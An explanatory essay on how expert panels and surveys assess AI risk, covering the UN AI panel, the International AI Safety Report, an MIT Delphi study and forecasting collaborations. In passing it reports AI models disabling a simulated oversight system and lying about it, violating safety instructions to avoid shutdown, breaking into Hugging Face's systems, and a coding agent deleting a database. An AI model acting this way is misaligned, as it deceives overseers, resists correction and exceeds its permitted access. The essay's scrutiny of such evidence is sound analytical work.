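On economics, the criticism is too strong. The panel reports widely differing forecasts. Cautious ones have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others have the economy 5% to 7% larger over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey in which economists and AI researchers forecast the effects of slower and faster AI progress. Most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same rate of progress, because they disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI. Readers can see from this where more evidence might help.

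Tucker and colleagues are right about loss of control. The panel writes that existing oversight cannot manage the danger adequately, and presents no opposing view. Many researchers think the danger is remote or the concept is confused, and it would be surprising if none of the panel's 40 members sympathized with them. If the panel was unanimous, that was worth stating, because it would be strong evidence that experts from very different backgrounds share the concern. Readers cannot tell whether all the members agreed or a minority kept quiet.

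The researchers also complain that frontier AI and catastrophic risk get too much space, at the expense of the unequal harms that existing systems cause. This complaint is harder to accept, because the panel writes at length about children's safety, fake sexual images, surveillance, the gap between rich and poor countries, and neglected languages. In Tigrinya, for instance, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". But the researchers are right to criticize the panel's method. The panel does not explain how it chose or ranked its topics, so readers who disagree with the ranking have no reasoning to assess.

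### The dispute over independence

Tucker and colleagues ask about independence from both governments and industry. Member states appointed the panel, and it reports on a political calendar it does not control. The panel says it "exercised full discretion" over the contents, and that the staff who helped with drafting reported to the panel on matters of substance. This is reassuring, but it describes what happened this time and sets no rule for a future dispute with a government.

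On money, the panel names its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation built on wealth from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts or any conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They compare three ways of handling such declarations:

- The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database.
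- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

They recommend the first for the AI panel, along with a committee that could make members withdraw from topics where they have a conflict of interest. They also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own views on AI policy.

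The critics also have ties, which notes beneath the article disclose. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

On 25 September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times, a British newspaper, that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article's headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. In its July press release, the panel had described its members as "independent of any government, company or institution".

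The panel's standing defence is that its members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions. This does not answer the charge, because a donor can influence a researcher whose next grant depends on them without giving any instructions. But "ties" can mean a large current grant to a member's own laboratory, a seat on a charity's board, or a fee for one lecture ten years ago, and these are not equally worrying. A public register would let readers judge each case instead of relying on the UN's assurances or a newspaper's accusation.

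It is also unclear which way such ties would bias the panel. Ties to OpenAI's funders could lead it to go easy on the company, but the September brief attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. Salvaggio suspects the opposite bias, because he thinks warnings about extremely powerful AI work as "free advertising" for the companies that sell it. If he is right, a harsh report could serve the industry as well as a mild one, so criticism of a company does not show that the panel is unbiased.

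In November, Kahl (2026) raised the same questions about the safety report in *One Expert, Many Seats*. He points out that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, and that the first reason it gave was the institute's "unique relationship" with Bengio as the report's chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research funding programme that supports a project he leads at LawZero, his non-profit. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing. He argues that each role may be properly governed while nobody checks how the roles fit together, and that two recent government answers in the House of Lords leave this unresolved.

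Among possible remedies for loss of control, the International AI Safety Report lists AI systems that make predictions but do not pursue goals of their own, and describes them as "trustworthy by design". LawZero, with which Bengio is affiliated, exists to develop such systems. The report lists the idea alongside many others and does not recommend it. Readers might still want to know about the connection, but although the opening pages give Bengio's affiliation, only those who already know what LawZero does would notice it.

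### Following a claim back to its source

Both reports number their references, so readers can check the support for a claim, which is sometimes weak. The UN panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped", and cites only a theoretical paper from 2015, before anyone had built a large language model. The claim may well be true, but a paper that old cannot show what methods existed in 2026. The panel cites nothing for its passage on how the risk of losing control grows.

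*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the panel's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to three documents, two from Anthropic and one from Mozilla, which had used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. The reference list confirms this, although the panel cites one of the three elsewhere in the report. The panel had few alternatives, because only developers and their partners had much access to the model. But it could have told readers that the evidence came from interested parties, especially since it complains elsewhere that companies design the tests of their own products.

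The panel describes one figure in its economics passage inconsistently. The main text gives 1.2% a year as the economists' median forecast for AI's contribution to American productivity growth, while the footnote describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth. The two differ because productivity would also grow without AI. A careful outsider can catch the inconsistency only because the panel printed both descriptions.

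The safety report often gives more detail than the UN panel does. The UN panel writes that in laboratories, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The safety report describes a similar experiment, in which models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it, and adds that the models had been given a goal to achieve "at all costs". Because the report includes that instruction, a sceptic can object that it invited the behaviour, and someone more worried can reply that users will give real systems careless instructions too.

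The two reports are far from independent, which limits how far they can confirm each other. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel also cites the safety report repeatedly and lists it twice under different numbers.

Readers of either report cannot trace a dissenting view to an individual panel member or reviewer. The economist Daron Acemoglu, known for his low estimates of AI's effect on productivity, was a senior adviser to the safety report. A reader can look up his published work but not what he thought of the draft, or whether the writers took his advice. Even a full list of references would not show which of the UN panel's 40 members had doubts about loss of control.

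Readers of the AI reports have months to check the references, but they cannot watch the experts question each other. Outsiders could see much more of the argument at the 1997 mammography conference, including the objections on the last morning and the minority report that two named members signed, but critics there had only that morning to respond.

They also have no right to a reply. Bengio and colleagues promise only to consider comments from the reviewers they chose. According to the United Nations, governments can question the UN panel when it updates the General Assembly, up to twice a year. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel plans to consult outside experts more widely before its next annual report, which governments will discuss in New York in May 2027. The panel has not promised to publish those experts' objections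 or its answers to them.

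## The 2026 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in Australia ran a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks from AI and published the results in June 2026. They collected anonymous ratings from 272 experts in 37 countries, rather than producing a single joint text as the UN panel did.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends, according to MIT's project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The meaning of this result depends on who answered and what the researchers counted as catastrophic.

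### The experts and the three rounds

Panelists needed two years in a relevant job, such as AI safety or governance, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and posted a form that let anyone volunteer. They could track responses only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. About 40% of the panel therefore seems to have come through professional networks or the volunteer form.

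More than two thirds of the experts who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Nine worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and two were from Africa. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to MIT the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Many of the experts are named among the paper's 188 authors, but outsiders can't tell who gave which rating.

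Experts estimated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk's estimate comes from a different group. For example, 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 34 in environmental harm.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers sent the experts histograms of the ratings and the anonymous written reasons for them. An AI model summarised the reasons, and experts could also read the full comments. The survey form was prefilled with each expert's earlier answers, which stood unless the expert changed them. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

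### What the scale counts as catastrophic

The 24 categories come from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalogue of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier lists. They fall into seven groups:

- discrimination and toxic content (3 categories);
- privacy and security (2);
- misinformation (2);
- deliberate misuse (3);
- people's dependence on AI (2);
- social, economic and environmental harm (6);
- failures and limits of AI systems themselves (6).

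For every risk, the experts had to say "how likely is each of the following levels of harm", in the wording given by MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study. They divided 100 points among five levels, which the researchers had defined for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten look like this:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
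| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or entrenched authoritarian rule |

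If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. An outcome is therefore catastrophic if it reaches the bottom row in even one column.

A shared scale like this would have settled the argument between Ada and Ben, who expected the same events but answered 10% and 2% because Ben counted only irreversible outcomes. Both would give "catastrophic" at least 10%, but they would also have to include the chance that AI costs the world $100 billion without killing anyone. If they thought that fairly likely, both might answer 40%, and nobody could tell from this figure that they put the chance of losing humanity's future at 2%.

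The financial threshold of $100 billion is low for a global catastrophe, at roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. One participant calculated that losses would reach it if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if society was otherwise flourishing.

Participants also understood the threshold differently, even though they had a detailed scale. Some put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by five years, and said that losses from scams or cyberattacks had already passed it. On that reading, five more years of losses at the current rate would count as a catastrophe, even without a single large disaster. An expert who pictured a single $100 billion event would presumably give a much lower probability. Another participant asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm that would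 not have happened without it.

The scale also contains value judgments. It puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The researchers acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that entrenched authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They accepted this imprecision to have one scale for all 24 risks.

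The Delphi study's percentages can't be compared with estimates of human extinction, such as "P(doom)", which Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) explains as the chance that AI will lead to an extinction-level event. An expert who gave catastrophe a 20% probability might think extinction almost as likely or practically impossible, and the survey didn't ask which. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

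Press coverage makes the distinction easy to miss. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the lead researchers, describes at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. His wording matches the scale, but a reader who overlooks the "or" will think the experts gave at least a 10% chance to more than a million deaths alone.

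### What the experts predicted

The experts considered two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, without extra precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
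|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at developing weapons | about 22% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| A race between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three of them are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. The other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

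The number of risks above 10% is inexact because some estimates are close to that threshold. False information averaged 12.8% under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different group of experts could have put it below 10%. The estimates of 11% and 12% under mitigations are even closer to the threshold.

The researchers also ranked the risks by average severity, scoring the levels from 1 to 5. False information came fifth, ahead of AI with conflicting goals, although the experts thought the latter more likely to be catastrophic. Such an average can give very different risks the same score. A risk that an expert considers certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5). Most governments would want to handle a certainty of a few dozen deaths differently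 from an even chance of a million.

### Averages and agreement

The experts did not agree on these probabilities. The researchers did not apply their consensus test to severity, because a simple cut-off does not suit answers spread over five levels. They published averages and distributions instead, and reported that the experts differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic".

An average can hide such differences, as a median could in the RAND/UCLA ratings, and it is easy to misread. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) made the headline claim that "one in five" scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. In fact, the experts gave an average probability of about one in five, so they could all have thought a catastrophe possible. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, on the project's own website, invites the same misreading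 by describing its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although the experts divided their points among levels instead of choosing one.

The consensus test applied to two other questions, on vulnerability and responsibility, which experts answered on scales from 1 to 5. The experts were in consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (A supplementary file gives the second figure as 50%, and the captions to the charts mention only the first condition.)

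Agreement was most common at the top of the scale. When the experts' median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was 5, they reached consensus in 81% of cases, compared with 14% when it was 3. The consensus rule explains part of this gap. If the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have answered 5, which nearly meets the second condition, but the median can be 3 even when few experts answered 3.

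All the experts, whatever their specialty, could also choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity, so the experts' worries did not simply follow the severity scores.

The published averages and medians describe the panel's final position and don't show how far the panel moved between rounds, but the written comments show that some experts changed their minds. After reading other comments, one expert raised their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly". Another revised their severity rating for the AI race because it could lead to many other disasters. Others explained why they kept their ratings. The researchers picked these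 comments partly for clarity and variety, so counting them would not show which response was more common.

### Who is vulnerable, and who should act

The experts rated seven kinds of actor, from AI developers to people affected by AI who don't use it. For almost every risk, they considered users and affected people highly or extremely vulnerable. They rated companies that supply computing power or data the least vulnerable. The experts assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned little to affected people, because those people have little power to reduce the risks. Of 14 economic sectors, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

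The researchers conclude that the people best placed to reduce the risks have too little incentive to do so. The ratings support the claim about who is best placed, but the experts rated responsibility and vulnerability, not incentives. The conclusion also relies on the economic argument that a company slowing down to improve safety bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit.

In the survey, "responsibility" combined whether an actor ought to act, whether it is able to, and how far it causes the harm. One participant rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for AI fraud, and compared the majority's view to calling judges responsible for crimes. This expert thought a regulator's job is to make somebody else deal with the fraud. An expert who gave regulators the top rating might fully agree about what regulators should do but count that as responsibility. The researchers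 acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive.

Experts were so confused about one risk, the welfare of AI systems, that the researchers left its results out of their main charts. Some had rated possible harm to AI systems, and others had rated harm to humans.

### Why the experts disagreed

The researchers explain the disagreement on each of the three main questions differently. They think disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risk. They see disagreement about responsibility as largely about values. Their example is whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for harm caused by several AI systems interacting. The answer depends on how much blame distant causes deserve and who should be legally liable, and more data would not settle either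 question.

The experts disagreed more about the severity of AI systems that pursue their own goals and of an AI-driven concentration of power than about the severity of cybercrime. The study points to the lack of past cases as a reason. Experts can start from existing records of cybercrime, but nobody has comparable figures for the other two risks.

This account is useful, but it leaves out much of the disagreement over definitions in the experts' comments. On vulnerability, one participant disputed the word "exposed" in the question, arguing that users suffer from attacks on AI systems but are not "exposed" to them, since attackers target developers and the companies deploying the systems. On AI with conflicting goals, some experts objected that current systems have no goals of their own. Another replied with the example of a coding program that deletes part of a company's database while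 carrying out a task, and described this as pursuing a goal. These experts could have agreed on how often such accidents would happen and still rated the risk differently.

Past cases would not remove these differences, because experts would still have to decide which cases to count. The feedback between rounds revealed some of the differences, but unlike the RAND/UCLA panels, the experts had no moderator who could rewrite a question halfway through.

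### Objections and replies

The experts may already have been unusually worried about AI. People who think AI is harmless have less reason to build a career on its risks or volunteer for a survey about them. Asking specialists may add to the bias, since someone who studies AI's environmental damage has probably already concluded that it matters. The researchers concede both points, but say they needed specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They also say they recruited from different fields and regions to get a variety of views, but this does not remove the bias if the most worried people in every field are the most likely to reply.

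A fifth of the experts dropped out before the end. The final averages would be too high if sceptics left because they found the exercise pointless, but the effect might be small if the busiest experts left. The researchers report the number but do not discuss it among the study's limitations.

Feedback can also pull people towards the group's answer. Everyone who continued saw the histograms, so there is no comparison group for measuring this effect. Answers on catastrophic outcomes remained widely spread, which suggests that the effect was not overwhelming. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would influence the answers. But experts imagined very different policies. One assumed mandatory tests before release and controls on computing power, another assumed measures that would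 slow AI progress, and a third thought that "cost-effective" ruled out doing enough. The fall from 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore can't be attributed to any particular policy.

The overlap between categories is a more serious problem for the headline number. If a developer rushed to release a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, experts could count the deaths under dangerous capabilities, weapons, the AI race and the failure of regulation. Experts also handled the overlap in opposite ways. One gave failed governance a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, while another rated opaque AI decisions low because the harms they lead to belonged in other categories. The false information category covers only mistakes that AI spreads "inadvertently", but some experts justified their ratings by citing scams and propaganda.

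MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one figure. The combined probability depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 categories described the same possible event, the chance would be 10%.

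Finally, nobody has checked the forecasts against events, and most of the five years still lie ahead. Some outcomes will be hard to check even in 2030, because people may disagree about whether a "global loss of privacy" has happened. The researchers acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, but note that the averages are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is weak support, because 2% is also within a factor of ten of 20%, and the platform question they cite uses different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

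Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that nuclear power and aviation would not tolerate risks of 10%. This is plainly true if the risk is a million deaths, but less obvious if it is $100 billion in lost wages spread over the world. The survey doesn't show how much of the 10% comes from each kind of outcome.

### The studies that should follow

The researchers propose several ways to deal with these problems. In a separate Delphi study, experts could agree on the severity scale before using it to estimate risks. This proposal would do the most to make the percentages meaningful, particularly if the experts also decided whether to add up losses over the years and separated deaths from financial losses. Another Delphi study could ask experts which precautions work and what they cost, which the 2026 study left out.

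Repeating the survey would show how opinion changes as AI improves. The experts answered this one before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The researchers would also weight the answers to correct for groups underrepresented on the panel, and split the most worrying categories into narrower ones. According to MIT Sloan, they next plan to compare the experts' concerns with what AI developers and large companies say publicly about how they are responding to the risks.

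The study suggests adversarial collaboration for disagreements that more rounds of rating would not resolve. In this approach, people on opposing sides work together to find out why they disagree.

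## Forecasters on opposite sides of the AI risk debate

The Forecasting Research Institute had already organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in 2023. It paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger to spend two months finding out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they started, but understood much better where they differed.

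### The tournament that came first

The project followed up a tournament the institute ran between June and October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters took part, 89 of them experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

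The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers thought the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. When Alexander wrote this in July 2023, the institute had already run a smaller project on AI alone, which gave the two sides more time to consider each other's arguments.

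### Eight weeks with the other side

The researchers picked 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and argued their case well. They also looked for 11 "concerned" participants likely to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the researchers chose groups with widely differing views, the groups' forecasts are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

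The two sides had equal numbers, much like the balanced panels that NIH gave up because the advocates quarrelled, but these participants did not have to write a joint statement, so nobody had to give way. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which both tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

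Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or annual output stayed below $1 trillion. Over the two months, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited government and public reactions to AI after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

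In a final survey, each group fairly summarised most of the other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding as the cause of the dispute, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

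A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Their unfamiliarity might explain their lack of worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The sceptics in the institute's project read the material and questioned specialists for hours, and their estimates still stayed close to 0.1%.

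### Looking for a question that matters to both sides

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. The group came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

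For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers the researchers worked out what each person would believe if it did not happen. They then calculated two things:

- the value of information, which is how much one person should expect to learn about the risk from the answer;
- the value of discrimination, which is how much closer together (or further apart) the answer should bring two people.

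An alarming event can score low on both measures. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics thought such incidents so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether they happened.

The strongest crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach a particular conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Here are the forecasts of two participants, under the aliases the researchers gave them:

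| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, the researchers needed one probability for the finding. They converted both forecasts into odds and took the geometric mean:

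1. Blake's odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.176.
2. Yael's odds are 0.315 ÷ 0.685, or about 0.460.
3. The geometric mean is √(0.176 × 0.460), or about 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%.
4. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

So the best question they found would be expected to narrow this pair's 22.7-point gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, to 21.48 points. The difference apparently comes from their logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%.

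Yael would not expect the gap to narrow by even that one point. With her own probability of 31.5% instead of the combined 22.2%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to push her estimate in a particular direction. The expected narrowing appears only because Blake's doubts lower the combined probability. The gap narrows only if the evaluators find nothing and Yael lowers her estimate. If they find the dangerous abilities, Blake's estimate barely changes and the gap widens.

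Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if the evaluators found these abilities. Versions of this question were the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

People may still disagree about the answer when it comes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether a model would count as copying itself if it started new instances, or only if it broke into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. For example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, which was alarming, but that alone does not mean that they copied themselves or evaded a shutdown.

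Some of the forecasts were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if the two deadly incidents happened. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than the median forecast if the incidents did not happen. Small differences between cruxes therefore deserve little weight, particularly with only 11 people on each side.

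### Broader outcomes and longer horizons

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. It included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, if AI or its misuse was the cause. These are the median forecasts, starting with the project's main question:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
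|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

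Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement shrank with broader outcomes and longer horizons. This is clearly true of longer horizons, but whether it is true of broader outcomes depends on how one measures disagreement. The concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics' on the main question and less than five times theirs on the wider set of outcomes before 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to about 27. It falls to 10 points only when the question covers a thousand years.

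So the dispute was mostly about timing, not definitions. Ada and Ben gave different numbers because they meant different things by "catastrophe", whereas these participants shared a written definition and were still 20 points apart. Because of that definition, however, someone who saw only the sceptics' 0.12% might think they expected AI to turn out well, when they gave it a 30% chance of doing terrible damage in the next thousand years. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

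The two groups also feared different outcomes, though their totals were similar. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to people misusing AI in ways that made life miserable (4% against 2% by 2100). The concerned group gave a far higher probability to AI deliberately wiping out humanity (12% against 0.02%).

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the arguments of opposing experts such as Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. It finds that disputes over existential risk are mainly about causes and predictions. Definitions and values matter much more in disputes about AI companions, where people disagree about what human connection is.

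The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 there would be "powerful AI", which would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that the remaining tasks might matter a great deal, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to use such systems widely.

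### Whom each side would believe

Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change.

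Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. A participant could reasonably think that if careful people change their minds, something important must have happened. Either way, a statement from one side's favourite experts would do little to persuade the other side, however well argued.

The researchers trace the distrust to different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. Concerned participants gave more weight to theory and pointed out that the arrival of humans had been disastrous for many less intelligent species.

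A commenter on the institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. If they trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, the commenter argued, it may be special pleading. Another commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite. The project can't settle this because everyone in it was forecasting AI.

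### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the 2023 cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but some forecasts from the earlier tournament can already be checked. The median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, for AI advances that later took place, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

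Both groups predicted slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This counts against the sceptics' general expectation that technology takes longer than enthusiasts think. It doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is wrong by a similar factor, because many of them expected AI to become very capable but doubted that it would then kill everyone. On a question about AI's coding ability by 2030, for instance, the median sceptic gave a 70% chance of success, slightly more than the concerned group did, and put the existential risk at 0.12% whether or not AI succeeded.

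In 2025 the institute also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks a standing group of experts for new forecasts at regular intervals. A panel can build a track record on questions whose answers will be known within a few years, but not on forecasts about 2100.

### Common ground between two camps

In November 2025, five writers from two well-known camps in the AI risk debate published a joint text under their own names. Three had written *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade and that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. The other two, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual economic change like that brought by earlier inventions.

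*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues, 2025) describes an agreement that depends on the term "strong AGI". Until strong AGI arrives, if it ever does, both camps see AI as mainly a normal technology, meaning a tool that people use. The five writers also expected existing benchmarks to reach their ceiling by about 2028, but did not think high scores would mean that AI could do the corresponding jobs. They expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks, and to be unsuitable where errors are intolerable, until at least 2029. They also found considerable overlap in their policy priorities.

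The condition about strong AGI lets both camps sign without giving up their main beliefs. It also shows where they disagree, because it leaves open whether such a system is coming soon and how quickly it would change the world. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* camp had called its biggest disagreement with the other camp "paradigmatic". It expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and so to overcome the limits the other camp relied on. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise explain why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

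The text will be harder to apply if people can't agree whether strong AGI has arrived, and within a year they were arguing about whether GPT-6 Astra counted. People who thought it did might say that the two camps' agreement had lapsed, and the others would say that it still held.

### Is it useful to know why people disagree?

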